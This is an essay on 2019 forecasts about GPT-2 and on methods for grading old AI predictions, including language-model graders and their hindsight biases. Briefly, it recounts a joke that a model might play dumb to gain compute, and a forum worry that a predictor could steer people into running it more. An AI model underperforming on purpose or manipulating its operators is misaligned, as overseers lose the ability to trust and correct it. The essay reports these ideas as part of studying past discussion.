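A reader of the essay on LessWrong made a bolder claim about the same period, expecting strong AI to need new theoretical ideas, not just larger versions of existing algorithms. The reader was confident that it would not arrive within five to ten years, or by 2027 at the latest, using only concepts published by 2017. The transformer and the method of training a system on human ratings had both been published by then. Developers have since added newer techniques, such as training models to reason at length, and people still disagree about what would count as strong AI, so the reader may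 yet be right.

### The announcement of 14 February 2019

GPT-2 is a program that predicts the next word of a text. When a user types the opening of an essay, it continues the essay one word at a time, predicting each word from all the text so far. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it learned from 40 gigabytes of internet text and could also answer questions, summarise and translate in a rudimentary way, although nobody had trained it for those tasks. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

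OpenAI released only a much smaller version of GPT-2 because it was worried about "malicious applications", especially the mass production of deceptive, biased or abusive text. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. The announcement also listed good uses, including writing assistants and better dialogue agents, so anyone who read it in full had seen the idea of a more capable chatbot.

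OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November 2019. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that a developer built a website where anyone could try the released models, and that the company Hugging Face made a conversational demo from GPT-2.

Some people were disappointed by GPT-2. On the evening of the announcement, latkes (2019) shared the news on the community site MetaFilter in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. An early commenter found it "somewhat depressing that there's no big new idea", since a relatively simple network seemed to be enough. Others thought the simplicity was the most important part of the news.

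### Would a larger model be better?

On 18 February Scott Alexander published *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* on his blog Slate Star Codex. He compared GPT-2's writing to dreams. In its continuation of a battle scene from Tolkien, Gimli the dwarf kills an orc but then turns out not to have joined the battle, and it is unclear whether there is one Ring or two. Alexander still thought the model had picked up a rudimentary understanding of the world, because predicting language requires it.

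The post has 188 comments, of which roughly 20 make a claim that later events could support or contradict. The others are mostly about dreams, school essays, Tolkien and the wording of a line from *Star Wars*. The comments discussed here come mainly from those 20 and represent different views, so they don't show how common each view was. The readers were also self-selected and had a strong interest in AI. The comments date from the days after the post, and one by Maxander compares opinions with those of "a week ago".

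Maxander argued most clearly for scale, writing that the researchers had mostly enlarged a model from the year before, so there was "every reason to believe" that enlarging it again would give better results. Maxander had heard the argument that human-level AI needed few or no fundamental advances, only the right mix of known ingredients and a small fortune in computing, and now found it substantially more plausible. No one in the thread came closer to saying that GPT-2 had shortened timelines, and Maxander gave no date.

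The writer Freddie deBoer disagreed in several places. He saw only "probabilistic associations between terms", with no model of the world behind them. He thought too many readers assumed progress would "scale linearly" into something coherent, and he asked another commenter how they knew more text would bring a similar gain in quality.

In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, which had the same basic design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters, and its writing was far more coherent. This clearly supports Maxander's view. DeBoer was right on one point, that progress is not linear, though probably without meaning it technically. Researchers at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows, but each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computing power.

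Some commenters tried to work out how much more text future models could train on. BlindKungFuMaster estimated that about 200,000 novels appear in English each year, at 400,000 letters each, or 80 gigabytes a year. On that basis, a model for writing novels could train on ten times as much text as GPT-2 by using five years' worth of novels, or at most a hundred times as much by using 50 years' worth. A user called jp replied that a developer could train on every kind of text and "finish off on novels", because a model that has learned language in general needs little extra training for most other tasks.

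Developers did what jp described. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At four letters each, that is 1.2 terabytes, or 30 times GPT-2's 40 gigabytes. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,500 times as much as GPT-2. BlindKungFuMaster's arithmetic was right for novels, but the limit turned out not to matter.

AISec, who claimed to work in the field, gave the most specific forecast. AISec thought GPT-2 lacked a running record of which characters were dead, hurt or fighting, and expected a new design with such a record within a couple of years. AISec said that, combined with a program that drafts outlines, it could rival a grade-school child's stories "in the next year or so". GPT-3 appeared sixteen months later and could write stories of roughly that standard, but it had neither the record of characters nor the outline program.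 The forecast was about right on the date but wrong about what would make the stories possible, an error that is hard to notice for a reader who checks only whether the ability arrived.

### Imitation and understanding

Many of the sceptical comments were about what GPT-2 was, which makes them harder to check. Michael Watts compared it to a person with Wernicke's aphasia, a language disorder in which people speak fluent, grammatical sentences with little meaning. He listed its mistakes, such as an army reduced to a "quagmire", and argued that a program could solve even Winograd schemas from patterns of grammar. Another commenter asked deBoer what a model of the world is, if not probabilistic associations between terms. A machine learning researcher who wrote to Alexander that week called GPT-2 a brute-force pattern matcher that blends up the internet. Alexander thought people do much the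 same thing, only blending more finely.

No later model could settle the argument about understanding, because people who agree on everything a model can do may still disagree on whether it understands. In another LessWrong discussion, a sceptic called GPT-2 a "remixing engine", a description someone could equally apply to GPT-3 or its successors.

Several sceptics made testable claims. jp had been right about training on general text, but thought that a model would probably need pictures or some other direct contact with the world to become coherent, and added "I hope". GPT-3 learned from text alone. Another user, sorrento, wrote that "You can't do logical thinking with this framework", giving the example of adding two apples to two apples. GPT-3 could add small numbers, so the claim was wrong as stated. But sorrento also allowed that logic and planning might somehow be built on top of the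 work, and later systems that reason at length do start from language models.

vV_Vv raised the most careful doubt, writing that a neural network can be trained to add numbers up to a certain length, but that its accuracy will "drop off a cliff" on slightly longer ones, however much data or computing power it has. OpenAI's tests of GPT-3, a general model not trained specifically on sums, show such a drop. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but got about 80% of three-digit sums right and only about a quarter of four-digit sums. The weakness was real in 2019, but AI's gold-medal Olympiad scores in 2025 show that it was a poor guide to progress over the next six years.

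In late February, Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) drew a different lesson from the same mistakes. She found GPT-2's prose disturbingly good when she skimmed it and incoherent when she read closely. In OpenAI's sample news story about unicorns, the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and they may descend from humans and unicorns. She concluded that people often read and write without concentrating, and that a machine could already pass for human with readers in that state. Most judges in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests made small talk, which fits her view well.

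### The LessWrong thread on risk

Almost nobody commenting on Alexander's post connected GPT-2 with a catastrophe. Maxander called the paper "distressing (or exciting, depending on your headspace)", and jp joked that the model might be playing dumb to get more computing power and Harry Potter fan fiction. LessWrong users discussed the risk seriously in Gurkenglas's short post *Implications of GPT-2* (2019). About half a dozen of its roughly 30 comments contain a checkable claim.

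Gurkenglas hoped that a later model able to write one side of a Turing test convincingly could also stand in for an AI safety researcher. Many copies of that researcher could then consult one another, an idea of Christiano's, and work on making AI safe. Gurkenglas also thought that a superintelligence built this way would not automatically be a "utility maximizer", a system that picks actions to achieve a goal, since GPT-2 only predicted text.

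One participant worried that training might produce a system that "wants" its current prediction to be perfect. Such a system might write something that causes people to run it many more times in situations where its prediction is bound to be perfect. Gurkenglas answered that training rewards only immediate accuracy, so the participant was "imagining ghosts in the machine". After more thought, the participant reclassified the problem as one of inner optimisers, meaning systems that acquire a goal of their own during training. They didn't settle the argument. Developers now also train assistants to please human raters and complete tasks, and Gurkenglas's defence of pure prediction doesn't apply to that later training.

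The same participant was also "pretty sure" that GPT-2 could not correctly continue "if we sort the list [3,1,2,2] we get [1,". A reply reported that the small public version produced lists that were somewhat more sorted than not. The participant then realized that a model might get this right merely because "2,3" is more common online than "3,2", and proposed a harder test, the median of [9,2,1,6,8]. The participant predicted that GPT-2 would fail problems like this at least one time in five, which is a modest claim, since even a model that was right 75% of the time would be consistent with the prediction.

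Somebody later replied that this sounded like "goal post moving" and that GPT-3 could do arithmetic without any arithmetic training. The reply cites the GPT-3 paper, so it was written in May 2020 or later. The participant asked where the goalposts had moved, and the two then argued over the earlier phrase "the exact same problem but with different labels". One considered "1+1=" and "1+2=" the same problem with different labels, while the other considered them different problems and counted only a change of name, such as X for Y, as relabelling.

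The participant had the better case, because the prediction was about GPT-2 and the success of a larger model a year later doesn't refute it. The full GPT-2 is public, so anyone can still run the median test, which is rarely possible with an old remark about AI. However, the reply was a more useful guide to where language models were heading than the participant's doubts were.

The thread also contains an early discussion of prompting. Gurkenglas expected that a sufficiently better GPT-2 could pass a Turing test if its text began by announcing the transcript of a passing one. Somebody suggested announcing a conversation between two people instead, and there was also a call for a theory of which prompts are useful and safe. The choice of prompt later made a large difference in Jones and Bergen's tests. "Simulators", an essay of September 2022, links to *Implications of GPT-2*, as does a comment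 of 25 December 2022 on a post about ChatGPT. People have little reason to link to old posts that don't look good in hindsight, so links like these mainly help readers find the ones that do.

### Essays, spam and what nobody mentioned

Alexander's readers predicted misuse better than almost anything else. Murphy wondered how soon teachers would have to deal with machine-written essays, and wrote that someone with fewer scruples could sell them to students for $19.99 a month, sell colleges a service to detect them, and then sell students a more expensive service that fools the detector. OpenAI began charging $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus in February 2023, and other companies soon sold detectors and tools for evading them. Murphy gave no date or probability, but few other comments in the thread match the 2020s as closely.

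These comments, also from February 2019, deal with similar effects.

| Commenter | Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Protagoras | Students who cheat would leap at machine-written papers "really soon" | It became common after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 |
| sorrento | Somebody would almost certainly copy the model and publish it | OpenAI published the full model itself nine months later |
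| BlindKungFuMaster | People who can't write would produce readable text, and traditional media would suffer | The first part came true; the second is hard to separate from older troubles |
| AlexanderTheGrand | In a debate, GPT-2 would make up statistics, perhaps convincingly | Invented facts became one of the best-known faults of language models |
| peterispaikens | Public detectors would always be flawed, because forgers could test against them | OpenAI withdrew a detector in 2023, citing its low accuracy |
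| MawBTS | Humans might have written the samples | Anyone can now run the model and get similar text |

No comment in either thread predicts a general assistant that follows instructions. The closest suggestions are tools for writers. JASSCC imagined an author who jots down a few phrases and has the machine write the rest, and tossrock added that readers could use another network to condense the result. The only existing assistant mentioned in the thread is a Google Home, which plays a song called "Turn on the Lights" when its owner asks it to turn on the lights.

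One exchange shows why it was hard to predict that language models would become assistants. The prompt for Alexander's Civil War essay began "For today's homework assignment", and readers noticed that GPT-2 had imitated a student's padding. AISec explained that a different opening would have produced a different style. GPT-2 generated a plausible continuation of the prompt, whether or not that was what the user wanted. OpenAI later closed much of that gap by training its models on human ratings, which nobody in these threads suggested for GPT-2.

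None of the commenters predicted that hundreds of millions of people would use such a program, or that it would write computer code. They were reacting to a few samples of prose, which may be why they thought mainly about prose. OpenAI's list of dialogue agents and the Hugging Face demo show that others had chat in mind that year, but neither included a forecast of how many people would use it.

### What people later said they had expected

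After GPT-3 came out, Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis* accused AI researchers of having no coherent model of how progress happens and of learning nothing from their failed predictions. He thought their public statements would have been the same whether or not larger models kept improving. The 2019 threads support him only a little, because most of the commenters were not researchers. Maxander had stated the main idea within days of the announcement, so it was at least available to the blog's readers. A year later it was still controversial. Marcus's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in early 2020, treats GPT-2 as a costly test of John Locke's view that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience, and argues that the test went badly.

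Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked on a long report about AI timelines from May 2019, three months after GPT-2, to July 2020, a month after GPT-3. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalls that the report implied about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. These figures were close to her overall view, although her own probabilities "bounced around quite a lot". Readers can check the figures against the draft she posted in September 2020, but the draft doesn't show how her own probabilities moved. By 2022, after seeing GPT-2's successors, she had moved her median to about 2040, so even if GPT-2 shortened her timelines in 2019, they were still much longer than they later became.

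In *Updating my AI timelines*, a forecaster recalls building a model that predicted human-level language models by 2030 and not trusting it. After using ChatGPT and similar programs, the forecaster decided that a kind of problem that had looked like a strong barrier was no harder than summarising a document. The forecaster attributed this change of mind to "my own prior state of ignorance", not to any new ability in GPT-3.5. People who were surprised by ChatGPT could easily remember a sudden advance in the technology, when part of what changed was how much they knew about it.

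## Grading old statements after the outcome is known

In February 2019, Maxander commented that a larger GPT-2 would probably be better. It is now the most quotable comment in a thread of 188, but a reader that week would have had little reason to single it out. People who choose and interpret these comments today know about GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so hindsight can distort their reading even when the text is unchanged. Hindsight similarly distorted how Fischhoff's students read the Gurkha passage.

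### A comment about car doors

In 2022 Dan Luu, a programmer who writes essays on his website, reviewed the track records of futurists. He took the names from a list on Wikipedia, which kept him from picking only those who had done badly. A dispute arose over his appendix, which criticised Holden Karnofsky for judging Ray Kurzweil's predictions to be somewhere between fine and mediocre.

Karnofsky had relied partly on LessWrong volunteers who rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Luu objected that Karnofsky's figure of 12% true came from pooling all the ratings, although the volunteers had skipped predictions as they pleased. Averaging the ratings for each prediction, Luu found that only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". A critic on LessWrong excluded nine volunteers who had skipped many predictions and counted 3 true predictions by the average, 6 by the median and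 14 by the most common rating. Vague wording explains some of the spread in ratings. The most common rating for a prediction about cochlear implants was "true", but many volunteers gave it a 4 or 5, probably because they disagreed about what "very effective" and "widely used" meant.

Luu also asked why anyone should care what LessWrong readers think of a prediction. He wrote that the top comments on such forums are often obviously wrong, and gave an example behind a paywall, which one reader bought a subscription to see. Somebody had asked why so few cars have six doors, and the top comment answered that doors are expensive. Luu thought this plainly false, since cheap cars usually have four doors and expensive sports cars have two. The reader found the original comment, which had five upvotes. The comment may have been right. Another reader pointed out that it also mentioned crash safety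 and the small number of buyers, and guessed that two more doors might add $2,000 to the price.

A single comment can refute the claim that nobody on a forum held some view, and it shows that the idea was available to people who read it, but it is very weak evidence of how common the view was. If only 1% of a forum's top comments are plainly wrong, someone who has read 300 of them has a 95% chance of having seen at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and will probably remember it better than the others. On a forum where 10% are plainly wrong, the chance is close to 100%, so finding one bad comment barely helps to tell the two forums apart. The volunteers who rated Kurzweil also weren't a sample of the people who write or upvote top comments, and nearly half of them gave their names, so Luu could have looked at what they had written.

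Luu complained in the same appendix that almost nobody reads what they cite, then made a similar mistake. He repeated a claim that multiplying computing power by six raised a probability in Ajeya Cotra's report from 34% to 52%. In his source, the two probabilities were for no speedup and for a speedup of 144 × 6, or about 860 times. Luu corrected the essay after a commenter explained this.

Luu also refused to grade predictions that something "may" happen, because nothing could prove them wrong. That is reasonable for counting hits and misses. But one reader noticed that he criticised the futurists for being too certain, and the predictions left after discarding every hedged one can't show how certain the futurists were.

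### Examples that came to mind

Ben Garfinkel's 2022 review of Yudkowsky's record had a similar problem with selection, and Garfinkel himself called his examples cherry-picked. He argued that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers in the field.

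One critic replied that working on new problems leads to a mixed record. The critic thought most people with clean records had never made a big claim, so counting mistakes rewards people who say little or who adjust their forecasts towards everyone else's before speaking. The critic added that, in hindsight, it is easy to miss how many foolish things the rest of us would have said in Yudkowsky's position.

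After the discussion, Garfinkel explained how he had found the examples. A few years earlier he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists and found Yudkowsky's record worse than he had expected. He decided to publish after a 2022 post by Yudkowsky treated near-term extinction as virtually certain, and he used the cases that came to mind first. He had planned to cover only the "animating predictions" that guided each stage of Yudkowsky's work, but realised that the category was vague and his sample probably biased. He didn't want to spend the time on a full count.

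Garfinkel said he would write a second version explaining this selection, and would either defend his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky or drop it. He would also qualify or remove an example about theoretical arguments for how advanced AIs will behave, because two commenters had shown him a more favourable reading. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

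The label "cherry-picked" doesn't show how many predictions Garfinkel had to choose from. Five bad forecasts would be damning if he chose from six, but might be better than average if he chose from fifty. He had a stronger reply to the objection that anyone's youthful writing contains nonsense. Yudkowsky founded an organisation and spent years working on the early prediction, which is unusual, and it closely resembles what he predicts now. This suggests that graders could count only forecasts that people made sacrifices to act on, whoever the forecaster is. Garfinkel's discarded plan was close to this, and would have been harder to criticise with a clearer definition.

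*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* graded only predictions found in one document chosen in advance, the eBook of the 2008 debate, so both men had the same chance to look foolish. Searching its 700 pages was so painful that the grader advises ignoring anyone who claims a great track record without pointing to specific predictions. Choosing the document in advance stops a grader from hunting for passages elsewhere, but hindsight can still affect which document is chosen. People still read this one partly because AI turned out to matter.

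### One milestone out of 32

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. For each task, they gave the number of years until it had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In February 2023, six and a half years later, a grader ruled that 10 of the tasks had been achieved, when the researchers had expected about 9, and gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.19. On 3 March the grader changed two rulings and the score became 0.21.

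The published table shows that one of the two changed rulings accounts for the whole change in the average score. The grader had rounded each forecast down to the last probability the experts had reached, so every task got 10%, 50% or 90%. The ruling on beating the best players of the video game StarCraft went from achieved to not achieved, but the forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 either way. The ruling on explaining the moves in a computer game went from not achieved to achieved. Its forecast was 10%, so its score rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which raised the average over 32 tasks by 0.80 / 32 = 0.025.

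In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same 32 tasks with three judges and counted 11 achieved. His grading matches the first on 31 of them, but the two aren't independent because he and the first grader had compared notes. Their discussion shows why they had initially disagreed on several other tasks.

| Task | Reason for disagreement | First grader | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft players | DeepMind's program beat 99.8% of players but not the champions | Yes, then no | No |
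| Explain moves in a game | ChatGPT could do it for some games; the task said any game | No, then yes | Yes |
| Transcribe speech | The survey said "typical human"; Alexander at first remembered a higher standard | Yes | No, then yes |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person | Alexander's quick tests of ChatGPT against the opinions of bilingual friends | No | Yes, then no |
| Write a high-school essay that gets high marks | Microsoft's Bing chatbot came out around the cut-off date | No | Yes |

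Both graders thought that Bing could write the essay, and they graded it differently only because the first grader's cutoff date was before Bing's release. Counting the essay would have raised the experts' score to 0.24, almost as bad as answering 50% every time. The effect is this large because of the rounding. If a grader instead draws a straight line between the years the experts gave, the score is about 0.22 whether or not the essay counts.

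The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to, but the first grader counted only what laboratories had shown in public. This difference affects the whole list. For example, AI had not beaten the best human players of Angry Birds, perhaps because no laboratory had seriously tried. Dillon had met the same problem with Metaculus questions about things that nobody got round to doing.

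Alexander found the experts' accuracy "mind-boggling" until he looked at the 2022 survey, in which Grace asked the same questions, mostly of new people. Nine of the tasks had been achieved by the time he graded them, all before the experts' median dates, and the experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. In 2022 they expected a program to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though one had reached that level in 2019. Alexander suspects that people name a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the date, and that the number happened to fit in 2016. His article also grades two tasks inconsistently, which shows how easily rulings drift. It counts transcribing speech and building a scene from a video as achieved when it grades the 2016 survey, but not when it grades the 2022 one.

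Grades also go out of date. The 2016 panel expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2051. AI systems earned gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so a grader today would probably find the panel much too cautious about mathematics.

### Brundage marks his own work

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gave himself a Brier score of 0.22 in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). He found these forecasts much easier to grade than his 2016 ones because he had put most of them in a single blog post and worded most of them fairly objectively. A single post also makes it clear which forecasts to grade, so the forecaster can't leave out embarrassing ones by forgetting them. Brundage asked two outside researchers to help with the technical judgments.

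He had given a 60% chance that one of the top three programs in an annual StarCraft tournament would use deep learning. The fourth-place program did, and he graded his prediction as wrong, though he thought a looser reading of his words was somewhat plausible.

The eleven forecasts that Brundage ruled on have an average score of about 0.21, which would have been 0.19 if the StarCraft result had been in his favor. Three of them were about average scores on Atari games, and he ruled that all three came true. The first two came true because of a system that used far more computing power than earlier ones, and the third relied on results that used somewhat more training data than usual. Marc Bellemare, one of his outside helpers, thought that none of the three had come true if systems were compared at equal computing power. On that reading the average is 0.30, worse than always answering 50%.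 Brundage had not mentioned computing power in 2017, so his ruling was defensible, but a critic could have defended Bellemare's reading equally well.

Two easy forecasts also helped his average, which is 0.26 without them. He gave a 95% chance that nobody would build human-level AI in 2017, and 90% that no human would beat AlphaGo in a match. He called the AlphaGo forecast a "freebie in retrospect", then added that it may not have looked like one after Lee Sedol had won a game. A grader working on someone else's forecasts would find it much harder to notice this kind of hindsight.

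### Language models as graders

In a 2025 LessWrong discussion about fast takeoff, one participant hoped that people would use language models to grade MIRI's old predictions, and ideally those of people who had disagreed with MIRI. The participant had reread part of the 2021 conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano and thought Christiano looked mildly better, but added in an edit that they had not reached the Mathematical Olympiad forecasts, which favoured Yudkowsky. Nobody seems to have graded both camps this way yet, but two smaller experiments show what it would involve.

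*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) tested how well OpenAI's o3-mini could find and grade predictions in a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo that describes each year up to 2026. The paper's author first graded the scenario by hand, from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right), and found 19 of 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 entirely right. The model was fairly good at finding predictions. It listed 29, of which the author accepted 23, and it caught an explicit prediction that the author had missed. But it merged separate predictions, invented deadlines and gave a verdict on a prediction for 2030.

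The model's grades differed from the author's by 0.75 on average, on a scale where 0 is wrong, 1 is partly right and 2 is right. The author had rated 12 of the 19 predictions for 2022 and 2023 as right, 5 as partly right and 2 as wrong. Grading every prediction 1 would have given an average difference of 0.74, and grading every prediction 2 would have given 0.47. So without web search, which the author had used, the model did worse than grading every prediction 1 or every prediction 2. Newer models would probably do better.

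Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founders, ran the larger experiment in December 2025 and described it in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025). He downloaded every front page of the discussion site Hacker News for December 2015, 930 threads in all, including the one on OpenAI's founding. He then had GPT-5.1 give each thread's commenters letter grades, for about $58 in total. Taking a whole month of front pages is a good search rule because the choice of threads doesn't depend on the grader.

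The grading prompt told the model to use "our benefit of hindsight" and to give awards for the most prescient and most wrong comments. It never asked how likely anything had seemed in 2015. The resulting *Hall of Fame* ranks commenters by their average grade. Its top commenter earned one A+ for correctly predicting how the programming language Go would add a feature, and another for being "clear-eyed" about Go's complexity, which was an opinion about the language at the time, not a forecast. Nobody compared the model's grades with a human's.

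A grader has to know the outcome to say whether a statement came true, but is better off not knowing it when judging what the statement claimed and how bold it was at the time. Models have difficulty ignoring what they know. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) told nine models to answer 470 settled Metaculus questions using only what people knew before a given date, and compared questions settled before and after the end of each model's training. The models would have done equally well on both if the instruction had worked, but it did not. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that a model may know about events after its official cut-off date, or may be copying forecasts that people posted at the time.

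*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a test that would also work for old arguments about AI. It asks a model about a company's shares on a certain date without giving it any news, so a confident answer has to come from memory. A grader could give a model only the name "Yudkowsky" or "Hanson" and a year, and ask for a grade. If the model gives one, it is at least partly grading a reputation. Letting the model search for what people knew at the time can also reveal later events, though to a lesser extent. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimated that 1.65% of its search results did this, too few to affect its forecasting scores much. A few such pages would matter more to a grader who wants to know how a claim sounded in 2016.

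The order of the answers can also sway a model's judgment. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the strongest judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Adding votes hardly helped, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The weakest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. A model that compares Christiano with Yudkowsky should therefore see each pair of quotations in both orders. It should also grade each statement in a new session, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that visible earlier scores distort later ones.

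### What to settle before looking up the answer

A grader should first set a search rule that would lead anyone else to the same statements. For arguments about AI, the rule could cover every comment in a named thread, or everything that certain people posted on a particular blog between two dates. The same rule has to apply to pessimists and optimists, and the grader should publish the whole list, including statements too vague to score. Otherwise someone who wrote a hundred vague posts and one lucky forecast will look like an accurate forecaster.

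Next, someone should write down what each statement claims and what would make it true, preferably without seeing the author's name. For broad claims about language models, this person will already know the outcome, because everybody knows about ChatGPT. They are less likely to know it for narrow claims, since few people remember where a deep-learning program finished in a 2017 StarCraft tournament. The criteria also need a closing date and a rule for things that nobody attempted, the two points that caused the most trouble with the 2016 survey.

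Two people should then rule on the outcomes separately and publish both sets of rulings before discussing them. Where they differ, the grader can report the score under each reading. For Brundage, a range of 0.19 to 0.30 is less satisfying than a single score of 0.22, but it better reflects what can be learned from eleven forecasts. Language models could do the early steps for about six cents a thread, based on Karpathy's figures, if people check a random sample of the work.

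People can still agree on how to grade some forecasts before the outcome is known. Open Philanthropy's forecast gave "at least 10%" for transformative AI by 2036, so Karnofsky and his critics could still agree on what would count as a "locked in" change.
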